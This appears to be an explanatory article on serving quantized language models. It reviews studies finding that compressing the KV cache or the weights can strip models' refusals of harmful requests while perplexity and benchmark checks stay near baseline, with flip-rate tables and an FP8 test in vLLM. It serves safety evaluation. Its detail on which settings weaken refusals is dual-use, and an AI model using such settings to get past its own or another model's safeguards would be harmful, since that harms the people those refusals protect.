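# Serving quantized language models with perplexity monitoring but no safety test for each configuration

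## The serving operator, the settings and the metrics

Quantization means storing a language model's numbers with fewer bits, which introduces some rounding error. People who serve language models on their own or rented hardware use it to save memory. A model released with 16 bits per number can often run with 8 or 4, which lets the operator use a cheaper graphics processor (GPU) or serve more users on the same one. Before switching, an operator often checks that the quantized model still predicts text well and answers benchmark questions correctly, and that it runs faster than the original.

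Developers also train chat models to decline some requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, and none of those three checks tests whether a model still declines them. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found compressed models that passed the usual checks but refused fewer harmful requests than the uncompressed versions. Other studies found most compression harmless. Nearly all of this testing used open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with 1 to 72 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025. Newer and larger models may behave differently.

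### The operator and the two questions

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) imagine a serving operator who monitors perplexity (a score for how well a model predicts a reference text) and accuracy, but does not run a safety evaluation for each quantization configuration. They ask under what conditions compression can break a model's alignment without the monitored metrics showing it, and what lightweight diagnostic would reveal the risk before deployment. By alignment they mostly mean the trained tendency to refuse harmful requests.

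An operator can care about safety and still not test each configuration. The developer may have tested refusals thoroughly at 16 bits, or the operator may have done so a year ago. If someone then changes the precision and assumes the old safety result still applies, the new configuration goes untested.

Here, a configuration is one model together with its weight format, cache format and the other serving settings that affect its output. The baseline is the same model at its reference precision, usually 16-bit.

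### How the rounding works

Xu and colleagues use a standard scheme called affine quantization. Take a set of numbers whose smallest member is $x_{\min}$ and whose largest is $x_{\max}$, and suppose there are $b$ bits to store each one. The scheme computes a scale $s$ and a zero point $z$:

$$s = \frac{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}{2^b-1}, \qquad z = \mathrm{round}\left(-\frac{x_{\min}}{s}\right)$$

It then turns each number $x$ into an integer $x_q$, and later turns the integer back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

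$$x_q = \mathrm{clip}\left(\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{x}{s}+z\right),\ 0,\ 2^b-1\right), \qquad \hat{x} = (x_q - z)\,s$$

The scale is the distance between neighbouring values that the format can hold, and the zero point is the integer that stands for 0. "Clip" replaces any value outside the permitted range with the nearest limit. A symmetric variant drops the zero point.

Suppose the number to store is 0.33. How well it survives depends heavily on its neighbours:

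| Range of the whole set | Bits | Step $s$ | Zero point $z$ | 0.33 becomes the integer | Read back as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 5 | 7 | 0.40 |
| −1 to 14 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 to 14 | 8 | 0.059 | 17 | 23 | 0.353 |

In the second row, a single value of 14 stretches the range so much that every number between −0.5 and 0.5 rounds to zero. Using four more bits removes most of this error, and giving the 14 its own scale would too. Which numbers share a scale therefore matters about as much as the number of bits.

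That choice goes by the name of granularity. Llama 3.1 8B, a model that Meta released in 2024, keeps 1,024 key numbers per token in each layer, and a server could scale them in at least four ways:

- Per tensor: one scale for the whole layer, across all tokens and all 1,024 coordinates.
- Per token: one scale for each token's 1,024 numbers.
- Per channel: one scale for each coordinate, or channel, of the vector.
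- Per group: one scale for a run of neighbouring channels. Groups of 64, a common choice according to Xu and colleagues, would give 16 groups here.

Finer granularity reduces rounding error but requires storing more scales. In real models, the large values tend to appear in the same few channels across tokens. Per-token scaling does little about these outlier channels, because each token's vector contains the outlier, which stretches the range the scale must cover. Xu and colleagues trace some lost refusals to channels with small values that share a scale with an outlier.

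### Weight formats and cache formats

An operator can compress two different things. The first is the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, so someone can quantize them once, offline, and publish the file. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) treats GGUF, GPTQ and AWQ as the mainstream families for local deployment. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Its levels have names like Q8_0, Q5_K_M and Q2_K, where the digit gives the nominal bits per weight. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error made so far. AWQ identifies the weight channels that multiply the largest activations and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less precision. Operators mostly use GPTQ and AWQ to store weights as 4-bit integers (INT4).

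The other target is the key-value (KV) cache. The model stores a key vector and a value vector in each layer for every token it has processed, and it reads all of them again each time it produces a new token. The model computes these vectors only after a user sends a prompt, so the server has to round them as it goes, without knowing their range in advance.

Cache formats include integers (INT8 and INT4), which work as in the table above, and 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8). FP8 has two versions: e4m3, with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, and e5m2, with five and two. The extra exponent bit gives e5m2 a wider range, up to ±57,344. The extra mantissa bit gives e4m3 finer steps, which are 0.125 between 1 and 2, compared with 0.25 for e5m2. The *Quantized KV Cache* documentation page for SGLang, a common serving program, recommends e4m3 for accuracy.

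Eight-bit formats therefore differ in precision. An 8-bit integer grid stretched from −1 to 2 has steps of about 0.012, while the FP8 format e5m2 has steps about twenty times larger in the upper part of that range. But FP8 steps shrink near zero, so one large outlier does not erase the differences between small values as it does on an integer grid.

Serving programs have separate settings for weight and cache compression. In SGLang, for instance, `--quantization` controls the weights and `--kv-cache-dtype` controls the cache. An operator can run 4-bit weights with a 16-bit cache, do the reverse, or compress both, and each combination is a separate configuration.

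The same flag can lead to different arithmetic in different versions of vLLM, another widely used serving program. Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues explain in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM* that, on the paths they tested, the FP8 option stores the cache in FP8 and also runs the whole attention computation in FP8. AWS documentation describes a version of vLLM for Amazon's Trainium chips that stores keys and values in FP8 but does the attention arithmetic in BF16, a 16-bit format.

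Kübler and colleagues also found a fault that appeared only on NVIDIA's Hopper generation of GPUs. On a test of finding a fact hidden in a 128,000-token document, accuracy fell from 91% with a BF16 cache to 13% with FP8, because the hardware lost precision while adding up long sums. A software fix brought accuracy back to 89%. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, did not need the fix. The model and the flag were the same before and after the fix, so a configuration record without the software version and the hardware omits details that can change the output.

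### Why operators compress

The memory bill is easy to compute for Llama 3.1 8B. It has 32 layers, and each one stores both keys and values for 8 attention heads of 128 numbers:

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 = 65{,}536 \text{ numbers per token}$$

At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, that comes to 131,072 bytes per token. A conversation that fills the model's context window of 131,072 tokens needs 17.2 GB of cache, slightly more than the roughly 16 GB that the weights occupy. At 4 bits the same cache takes 4.3 GB before counting the scales. In one 4-bit format, NVFP4, the scales add a sixteenth of a byte per number, according to SGLang. This brings the cache to 4.8 GB, which is 3.56 times smaller than at 16 bits instead of 4 times.

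On a GPU with 80 GB of memory, the size of the cache limits how many users can be served at once. By default, vLLM uses at most 92% of the GPU's memory, or 73.6 GB, and the 16-bit weights leave about 57 GB of that. Ignoring working memory, this is enough for three full-length conversations with a 16-bit cache or eleven with a 4-bit cache. Short chats need only a small cache, so the case for quantizing it is much weaker.

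Speed improves too, because the GPU has less to read for each new token. With Llama 3.1 8B on an H100, a Hopper GPU, Kübler and colleagues found that an FP8 cache cut the delay added by each cached token to 54% of its 16-bit value. With eight concurrent requests of around 20,000 input tokens each, total output rose by 14.9%. Operators probably use the FP8 cache, since these savings are large and require only one command-line flag.

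### What perplexity measures

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of a reference text. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. To judge compression, an operator divides the compressed model's perplexity by the baseline's. A ratio of 1.03 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by about 3%, which most people would accept. Xu and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.03 for Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache, and in that setting the model answered 15.2% of the harmful requests that its baseline had refused.

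Xu and colleagues describe refusal as "a behavior, not a likelihood". Developers add it after the main training run, using methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer, or direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

Perplexity on ordinary text misses this behaviour for two reasons. First, encyclopedia articles and news stories seldom contain a harmful request followed by a polite refusal, so the score barely reflects how the model responds to such requests. Second, the model doesn't write anything during a perplexity test. It assigns a probability to each word of an existing text based on the words that precede it in that text, even if the model would have written different ones. In a conversation, the model continues from its own words, and an answer that opens by agreeing to help usually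 goes on to help.

Perplexity computed on harmful requests paired with the baseline's refusals might well change when refusals weaken, but the operator in this scenario does not monitor it.

Accuracy can also hold steady while refusals fall, because a mathematics benchmark, for example, tests only whether the model can still do mathematics. The same is true of the similarity scores in Kadadekar's study, such as BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which compare a model's answers with reference answers.

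To measure refusals directly, an operator needs a set of harmful prompts, the model's complete answers, and a judge, which is a classifier or second language model that labels each answer as a refusal or as compliance. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses. The operator also needs some harmless prompts, because a damaged model can start refusing them, which researchers call over-refusal.

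### What the serving programs do by default

The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou's paper calls cache quantization "a production default" in vLLM, TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA's serving library) and SGLang. That is mostly wrong if it refers to the libraries' default settings.

According to vLLM's documentation, the cache option defaults to `auto`, which keeps the model's own data type, so a model released in 16-bit form has a 16-bit cache unless the operator changes it. One documented exception is DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cache defaults to FP8 unless the operator selects 16 bits. SGLang's cache option also defaults to `auto`, with the same meaning. SGLang applies a weight quantization method only if the operator names one or loads a checkpoint that already has one.

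TensorRT-LLM works similarly. NVIDIA's *KV Cache System* lists `auto` as the default. *KV Cache*, a third-party copy of the documentation, explains that `auto` detects the precision from the model's configuration, while FP8 and the 4-bit format NVFP4 must be selected explicitly.

An operator who has never changed a cache setting can still be running a compressed cache, because the software may turn it on if whoever prepared the checkpoint marked it for one. NVIDIA's *FP8 KV Cache* documents this in a related product for edge devices, where one loader turns on FP8 automatically when the checkpoint's metadata specifies it. Operators should therefore read the startup configuration instead of relying on memory.

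"Production default" is closer to the truth if it means that the setting is available. The vLLM option accepts sixteen reduced-precision values, from FP8 down to 3 bits, though some are aliases or hardware-specific variants. The setting may also be becoming a real default. Kübler and colleagues, who work at AWS and Red Hat AI, conclude that an FP8 cache is ready to be "the default starting point" for many long-context deployments.

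The documentation and the research also differ on granularity. Xu and colleagues describe their main test setting, with one scale and one zero point per token, as matching production serving in vLLM. The names of some vLLM options, such as `int8_per_token_head`, suggest something close to it. But according to vLLM's *Quantized KV Cache*, the plain FP8 option uses one scale per tensor or, after calibration, one per attention head. If an operator sets only `fp8`, there is no calibration and every scale is 1.0. The tests that Xu and colleagues ran in vLLM itself are more direct evidence about this configuration than their simulations with per-token integers, which used a similar configuration.

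### What testers report

Most of the published guidance on cache formats concerns accuracy and speed. Kübler and colleagues tested their FP8 cache on long-document retrieval, competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and programming, with models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. On the reasoning tasks, the FP8 cache lowered accuracy by at most one or two points. Their testing was careful and more thorough than most operators could do alone, but it did not cover refusals. Someone who followed their recommendation would have good evidence on quality but none on safety, much like the operator in the scenario.

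SGLang's page on cache formats is similar, with results on three benchmarks of mathematics and science. In its preliminary figures for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed at 92% with a 4-bit cache. Its score on the harder AIME 2025 competition problems fell from 75% to 35%. An operator who checked only GSM8K would not have seen that drop, let alone any change in refusals.

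Independent testers often follow the same pattern. The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running models on a small budget, compared three 4-bit cache formats in vLLM on memory use, accuracy, token generation and speed.

None of this shows how many operators skip safety tests. Xu and colleagues describe a hypothetical operator and do not estimate how many real ones fit the description. Kadadekar's claim that people often screen quantized checkpoints on quality first and on safety later, "if at all", sounds plausible but comes without a count. The examples above are a handful of documents by people whose job is to make serving faster, so they can't support an estimate of the rate. A company could also run refusal tests on every configuration and never publish the results.

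Ready-made quantized checkpoints come from a separate group of publishers, who would report any measurements in their model cards. An operator who downloads a GPTQ or AWQ file should check whether its card gives a refusal result, and whether that result is for the quantized file or the original 16-bit model. A refusal score copied from the 16-bit model is a baseline and gives no evidence about the quantized file.

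## Refusals and perplexity when the attention cache is compressed

Xu and colleagues made the main measurements of refusals under cache compression, using eleven open-weight chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They left the weights at 16 bits. As each model ran, extra code rounded its new keys and values to between 2 and 8 bits, converted them back to 16 bits and passed them to the attention computation. This reproduces the rounding error of a compressed cache but saves no memory.

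The 1,894 prompts come from five sets. AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (320) contain harmful requests. XSTest has 200 unsafe requests and 250 harmless ones that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The team wrote another 63 prompts, covering direct harmful requests, private data and jailbreaks (prompts meant to trick a model into not refusing). The other 541, from IFEval, test whether a model follows formatting instructions. Excluding those and the harmless XSTest requests leaves about 1,100 prompts for measuring lost refusals.

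Each model generated at most 256 tokens, always using the most likely next token. WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, judged the answers. On a sample of 200 answers, it matched the agreed labels of two human annotators 94% of the time. The main score is the conditional flip rate, which is the share of prompts refused by the baseline that the compressed configuration answered.

### Flip rates by bit-width

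The table shows the conditional flip rate on AdvBench. The number in brackets is the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles divided by the baseline's, calculated from the perplexities Xu and colleagues list.

| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% (1.06) | 90.3% (6,900) | 80.6% (10,700) | 80.2% (8,110) |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7% (1.00) | 15.2% (1.03) | 17.1% (1.35) | 80.2% (27) |
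| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.2% (1.00) | 10.6% (1.10) | 11.4% (2.6) | 93.1% (107) |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.3% (1.00) | 5.4% (1.03) | 20.1% (1.26) | 83.1% (42) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.6% (1.00) | 4.8% (1.19) | 43.7% (4.9) | 98.0% (146) |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0% (1.00) | 3.7% (1.09) | 51.6% (9.1) | 85.5% (13,800) |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.0% (1.00) | 1.8% (1.03) | 2.4% (2.4) | 87.2% (3,940) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% (1.00) | 0.8% (1.12) | 1.7% (4.8) | 58.1% (254) |
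| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% (1.00) | 0.2% (1.02) | 0.8% (1.52) | 91.8% (335) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.0% (1.00) | 0.2% (1.10) | 1.2% (3.6) | 98.4% (2,680) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.0% (1.00) | 0.0% (1.02) | 1.2% (1.20) | 50.0% (9.9) |

Every model lost at least half of its refusals at 2 bits, and none lost more than 3.2% at 8 bits. Between 2 and 8 bits, the loss depends almost entirely on the model. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits, while Qwen-2.5-7B, a model of similar size, lost 90.3% at 4 bits. A test of one model at 4 bits is therefore very weak evidence about how another model will behave at that setting.

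In all three families with two sizes or generations, the larger model lost fewer refusals at 4 bits: 0.2% versus 90.3% for Qwen, 1.8% versus 5.4% for Yi, and none versus 15.2% for Mistral. Size may not be the reason, since Mistral-Small is also newer than Mistral-7B. One appendix also describes the rounding for Qwen-2.5-72B as per-channel, while the setup for the smaller models was per-token. Per-channel scales usually cause less damage, so if the appendix is right, the two Qwen results are not directly comparable.

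The share of refusals lost also depends on the prompts. At 4 bits, DeepSeek-7B lost 13.3% of its refusals on HarmBench, compared with 3.7% on AdvBench, and Phi-3.5-mini lost 15.8%, compared with 4.8%. The baselines refuse far fewer HarmBench prompts (51.9% for DeepSeek-7B, compared with 93.8% on AdvBench), so HarmBench probably contains more requests that these models only narrowly refuse. Llama 3.1 8B similarly lost 0.8% of its AdvBench refusals at 4 bits but 23.1% of its refusals on the jailbreaks in the team's own set, though the second figure is only 3 prompts out of 13.

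These results all come from simulated rounding, so Xu and colleagues also stored the cache in real low-precision formats on an AMD accelerator. There, Qwen-2.5-7B refused all 19 direct harmful requests with a 16-bit cache, 18 with 8-bit integers and none with 4-bit integers. The one request it stopped refusing at 8 bits was also the only one it stopped refusing in the simulated 8-bit run. Nineteen requests are too few to estimate a refusal rate, but enough to show that the collapse at 4 bits is not an artefact of the simulation.

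### Perplexity scored as an alarm

Suppose an operator rejects any configuration whose perplexity rises by more than 5%. Suppose also that losing 5% or more of the baseline's refusals counts as dangerous. Both limits are only illustrations, and neither is an industry standard. Applied to the eleven models at 4 bits, they give these results:

| Model | Rise in perplexity | AdvBench flips | Alarm on AdvBench | HarmBench flips | Alarm on HarmBench |
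|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | about 690,000% | 90.3% | caught | 85.5% | caught |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.3% | 10.6% | caught | 15.8% | caught |
| Mistral-7B | 2.9% | 15.2% | missed | 20.2% | missed |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 2.8% | 5.4% | missed | 11.3% | missed |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 19.1% | 4.8% | false alarm | 15.8% | caught |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 0.8% | false alarm | 5.3% | caught |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 10.2% | 0.2% | false alarm | 1.4% | false alarm |
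| DeepSeek-7B | 9.3% | 3.7% | false alarm | 13.3% | caught |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 3.1% | 1.8% | correct pass | 9.9% | missed |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.3% | 0.0% | correct pass | 2.0% | correct pass |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.6% | 0.2% | correct pass | 0.4% | correct pass |

On AdvBench, the alarm catches two dangerous configurations and misses two, with four false alarms and three correct passes. This is poor because a coin flip would also catch half of the dangerous ones on average. On HarmBench, the alarm catches five and misses three, with one false alarm and two correct passes.

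Some of these entries depend on a few prompts. Yi-1.5-9B flipped on 26 of the 478 AdvBench prompts that its baseline refused, and with three fewer flips it would have been a correct pass. Phi-3.5-mini flipped on 24 of 504, and two more flips would have turned its false alarm into a catch. Mistral-7B is a much clearer miss, with 50 flips out of 328 and a 95% confidence interval from 11.8% to 19.5%. Xu and colleagues report Mixtral's rate at 4 bits as 10.2%, 10.6% or 12.5% in different tables, but all three are above the limit.

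A stricter limit of 2.5% would have caught every dangerous configuration on both prompt sets. But it would also have rejected nine of the eleven models, five of which were below the danger line on AdvBench, and it was picked with the results already known. No limit could rank these models by risk, because some have almost the same perplexity ratio but very different flip rates. Perplexity rose by about 3% for both Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-34B, but Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its AdvBench refusals and Yi-1.5-34B lost 1.8%. It rose by about 10% for both Mixtral and Qwen-2.5-72B, which lost 10.6% and 0.2% respectively.

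Xu and colleagues define a "safe" zone as a perplexity change below 2% and mistakenly place Mistral-7B inside it at 4 bits, where perplexity rose 2.9%, from 5.22 to 5.37. They also say Mistral-Small-24B stays in the zone at 3 bits, where its perplexity was 20% above the baseline. The Mistral-7B result still matters because many operators would accept a 3% rise, but an operator who used a 2% limit would have noticed the rise.

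The alarm looks much better when the lower bit-widths are included. Of the 44 combinations of model and bit-width in the AdvBench results, 21 are above the danger line, and perplexity rose by more than 5% in 19 of those. The two silent failures are Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B at 4 bits. Every configuration that lost more than a fifth of its refusals had a perplexity at least 25% above its baseline, and usually far more. This contradicts Xu and colleagues' statement that, for most models, perplexity stays near the baseline at bit-widths where alignment has already collapsed.

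On HarmBench, refusals fell with no visible change in perplexity in a few more cases, including two with an 8-bit cache. In those two, Mixtral lost 12 of 120 refusals and Mistral-7B lost 7 of 114. The counts are small, but they make it harder to call an 8-bit cache safe for every model.

The largest number in the study, 90.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B, therefore describes a failure that the operator would notice at once. The model's perplexity was about 45,000 at 4 bits. Even at 6 bits it was 1,803, about 277 times the baseline. (The authors write "1,803×", but 1,803 is the perplexity, not the ratio.) An accuracy test would also have caught the failure. The share of IFEval prompts on which Qwen-2.5-7B followed every instruction fell from 69.5% at 16 bits to 59.9% at 8 and 16.8% at 6. At 8 bits the model had lost only 0.2% of its AdvBench refusals, so IFEval would have warned the operator before refusals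 fell much.

The remaining problem is real but smaller than the headline numbers suggest. A few configurations lost between 5% and 20% of their refusals while perplexity rose by about 3% or less. Even for Mistral-7B, the total refusal rate on AdvBench fell by only about one percentage point, because almost as many prompts flipped from an answer to a refusal as from a refusal to an answer. Xu and colleagues report no accuracy scores for Mistral-7B or Yi-1.5-9B at 4 bits, so an operator who also monitored accuracy might have seen it drop for one of these models.

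### Harmless prompts and broken answers

At 2 bits, all eleven models refused more of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so compression did not simply make them more willing to answer. They refused between 48% and 99% of the harmless prompts and answered between 31% and 83% of the unsafe prompts they had refused before compression. Yi-1.5-9B, for example, refused 85.2% of the harmless prompts, up from 2.0%, and answered 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models had lost the ability to tell harmless requests from unsafe ones.

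Some of these refusals may be garbled text. The instructions for the human annotators count garbled text as a refusal because it gives no harmful help, and the classifier seems to do much the same. With Llama 3.1 8B at 3 bits, 16 prompts flipped to compliance when the team compressed only the keys, but not when it compressed both keys and values. The answers to these prompts averaged 1,137 characters with only the keys compressed and 76 characters of mostly broken text with both compressed, so the extra damage only appeared to make the model safer. Measured with the 16-bit model, the long answers had a perplexity of 2.7 and the short ones 15.2.

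The same artefact could explain an odd result at 4 bits, where Qwen-2.5-7B refused 97.2% of harmless XSTest prompts but only 10% of harmful AdvBench prompts. A model that had only lost the ability to distinguish the two should refuse both at about the same rate. With a perplexity of 45,000, many of its answers may have been nonsense that the judge labelled as refusals after harmless prompts but not after harmful ones. However, the annotators' sample included answers from this model, and their close agreement with WildGuard is evidence against that explanation. A tester can usually tell whether a model is refusing or producing nonsense by reading twenty answers.

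Over-refusal rates did not reveal the silent failures. At 4 bits, the refusal rate on harmless prompts stayed within about two percentage points of the baseline for every model except Qwen-2.5-7B. For Mistral-7B, it fell from 7.2% to 6.8%. Mistral-7B lost only 4.1% of its refusals on the unsafe half of XSTest, so an operator who tested only on XSTest and allowed a loss of up to 5% would have approved the model.

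### FP8 caches in vLLM

Most of these results come from per-token integer rounding, which few operators use. To test a real server, Xu and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B on 100 AdvBench prompts in vLLM 0.13.0, using an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

| Cache format | Refusals out of 100 | Flips among the 99 baseline refusals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 99 | – | – |
| FP8 e4m3 | 93 | 7 (7.1%) | 3.5–13.9% |
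| FP8 e5m2 | 69 | 30 (30.3%) | 22.1–40.0% |

A simulated 8-bit integer cache flipped only 0.2% of refusals for the same model. So knowing that a cache is "8-bit" isn't enough to tell whether it is safe, and an operator needs to record which 8-bit format is in use.

The test covers only one model, by far the most fragile of the eleven at 4 bits, so it can't show how often an FP8 cache weakens refusals in general. The larger number is also for e5m2, the less common choice. The plain `fp8` setting in vLLM means e4m3, according to its documentation, so an operator has to request e5m2 by name. Xu and colleagues nevertheless call e5m2 the standard format in their ICML abstract.

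It is also unclear whether the FP8 scales were calibrated, because Xu and colleagues do not state how they set them. In the code shown in vLLM's *KV Cache* reference, every scale stays at 1.0 if the checkpoint contains no scales and the operator hasn't asked the server to calculate them. A 16-bit checkpoint normally contains none, so if the team changed only the cache format, its test almost certainly used the uncalibrated value of 1.0.

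Better scales might not have helped much. The e4m3 format holds values only up to 448, a much narrower range than that of e5m2. If the main problem had been values that exceeded the range, e5m2 should have kept more refusals than e4m3, but it kept far fewer. This suggests that the main problem was e5m2's coarser steps. A scale moves values into range but adds no mantissa bits, so most of the relative rounding error remains. The AMD test fits this explanation, because Qwen-2.5-7B still flipped on 3 of 19 prompts with an e4m3 variant that had a separate scale for each channel. Running the same 100 prompts in vLLM with and without calibration would settle the question and take little compute.

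Xu and colleagues report no perplexity for the vLLM runs, so it is also unclear whether a perplexity check would have revealed this failure. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) suggests that it would have. In that paper's tests, reasoning models from the Qwen2 family collapsed under vLLM's FP8 cache unless the first layer stayed at higher precision. A note on the comparison of formats, apparently for a Qwen2.5 model, gives a perplexity of 231 with the FP8 cache and 6.27 with a 16-bit one, a gap that an operator checking perplexity would not accept. But the hardware differs, and perplexity on the RTX 3090 could have been much lower. That card has no FP8 arithmetic, so it had to compute attention at higher precision, whereas Kübler and colleagues found that vLLM's FP8 option also changes the arithmetic on newer cards.

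### Speculative decoding and longer conversations

Some operators speed up a large model with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens at once and the large model checks them and keeps those it accepts. The server then reports its speed and an acceptance rate, and a damaged cache might show up in either. Xu and colleagues tried this with Qwen-2.5-7B as the large model and a Qwen-2.5 model of 0.5 billion parameters as the draft model, compressing only the large model's cache.

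| Cache of the large model | Tokens per second | Draft tokens accepted | Entropy | AdvBench prompts refused | Direct harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 25.3 | 38.8% | 1.29 | 87.5% | 63.2% |
| 8-bit | 20.6 | 38.6% | 1.28 | 85.0% | 57.9% |
| 4-bit | 17.0 | 23.5% | 2.28 | none | none |
| 3-bit | 24.2 | 43.4% | 2.26 | none | none |

The authors conclude that acceptance and speed gave no warning. This is clearly right at 3 bits, where the model refused nothing while acceptance was above the baseline and speed was nearly normal. It is less convincing at 4 bits, where acceptance fell by 15 points and speed by a third. An operator with a baseline would probably have investigated those drops. But nobody could set a useful limit on acceptance, because it fell in one failure and rose in the other. Entropy, which measures how uncertain the large model is about its next token,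 would have been a better signal because it rose by more than three-quarters in both failures.

The baseline refusal rates in this test are unexpectedly low. Without a draft model, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 94.7% of the same team's direct harmful requests and 99.0% of AdvBench. With a draft model, it refused 63.2% and 87.5%, even before compression. Speculative decoding should reproduce the larger model's choices, so adding a draft model should barely change these rates. The drop suggests that this setup altered the model's behaviour or that the prompts differed. The table is therefore weak evidence about how many refusals a server would lose.

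A compressed cache saves the most memory on long documents, so a loss of refusals that grew with length would be especially worrying. Xu and colleagues put between 512 and 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia text on subjects such as papermaking and tides before 100 AdvBench prompts, and recomputed the 16-bit baseline at each length. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost between 91% and 100% of its refusals at every length. Mistral-7B lost between 1.5% and 13.8%, with no steady trend. Its baseline refused only about 63 of the 100 prompts, so these percentages represent between one and nine lost refusals.

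The test gives no reason to expect longer context to make the loss worse, but it stops at 8,192 tokens, a sixteenth of the 131,072 that Llama 3.1 8B can hold. Kübler's team found the severe Hopper fault at 128,000 tokens. An operator who compresses the cache to serve very long documents should test refusals at those lengths.

Conversations with several turns show a similar split between the two models. The team scripted twelve exchanges in which a user builds trust or changes the subject before making a harmful request. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B answered 6 of the 8 requests its baseline had refused, while Mistral-7B answered none of its 6. Xu and colleagues write that such conversations amplify the loss of refusals, but their numbers don't support this. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 75% of its refusals in these conversations, compared with 90.3% on single AdvBench prompts.

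### Replications and newer models

There is little independent evidence so far. The Qwen collapse in *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding* confirms that some models perform badly with a compressed cache, but the tests measured only perplexity and accuracy. The closest thing to a replication comes from the original team, which followed its tests of eleven models with a test of OLMo-2-7B, a model from a separate developer. On the team's own 63 prompts, OLMo-2-7B showed the same sharp fall at low precision, losing no refusals at 4 bits, 10.7% at 3 bits and 57.1% at 2 bits.

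Another kind of cache compression deletes the tokens that seem least important instead of rounding the cached values. *AnchorKV* (2026) reports that one such method, FastKV, raised the average success rate of jailbreak attacks from 29.9% to 63.2%, and that the effect held across ten random seeds. According to the paper, a jailbreak's elaborate framing draws most of the attention, so the server deletes the words that make the request harmful. Quantization keeps every token, so this mechanism doesn't apply to it. But the result shows a second way that a cache method designed to preserve accuracy can weaken refusals.

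The title of *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026), a study of refusals under cache compression, suggests that keyword searches and classifiers may give different refusal counts. If a compressed model still declines but stops using stock phrases such as "I cannot", a keyword search will show a drop in refusals that a classifier does not. The flip rates above come from a classifier, so they should be less exposed to this error.

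For models from 2026 there is one direct test of refusals, and it found no loss. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares three versions of one model on the developer's own safety suite:

| Version of Beam | Cache | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16-bit | 88.9% | 81.5% |
| FP8 | FP8 | 89.7% | 81.6% |
| NVFP4 | 16-bit | 88.5% | 82.1% |

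This result is encouraging for FP8 caches on newer models, and a developer that publishes such a table has done the safety testing that the operator in this scenario skips. However, the table covers only one model, and the 4-bit version kept its cache at 16 bits, so the result is not evidence about 4-bit caches. The table also gives only totals, which can stay similar even when answers flip in both directions, as they did for Mistral-7B.

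## Refusals and quality scores when the weights are compressed

Research on this question goes back to at least 2024, when *Decoding Compressed Trust*, by Junyuan Hong and colleagues, examined how compression affects a model's trustworthiness. That year Zhichao Xu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind the cache study, argued in *Beyond Perplexity* that perplexity is a poor guide to safety after compression.

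Results from later studies conflict. One finds that two popular 4-bit weight formats weaken refusals in every model tested, while another finds 4-bit weights harmless for seven of nine models.

### Kadadekar's 51 configurations

The alarming result comes from Kadadekar's tests of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B. Each model ran at several GGUF levels, down to Q2_K, and as 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints, except Phi-2, whose AWQ conversion failed. The results fill 51 rows, with 40 for GGUF, including the baselines, and 11 for AWQ or GPTQ. The baseline is a 16-bit file for the four small models and an 8-bit file for the two 7B models.

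A row counts as hidden-danger if its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points while its quality score improves or stays within 2 points of the baseline. Nine rows meet this definition, including 7 of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ rows. A tenth row, Mistral 7B at Q2_K, narrowly misses it because its quality score fell by 2.12 points.

The last column of the table comes from Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), which describes the same data and has not been peer reviewed.

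| Model and format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusals, keyword count | Change in refusals, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
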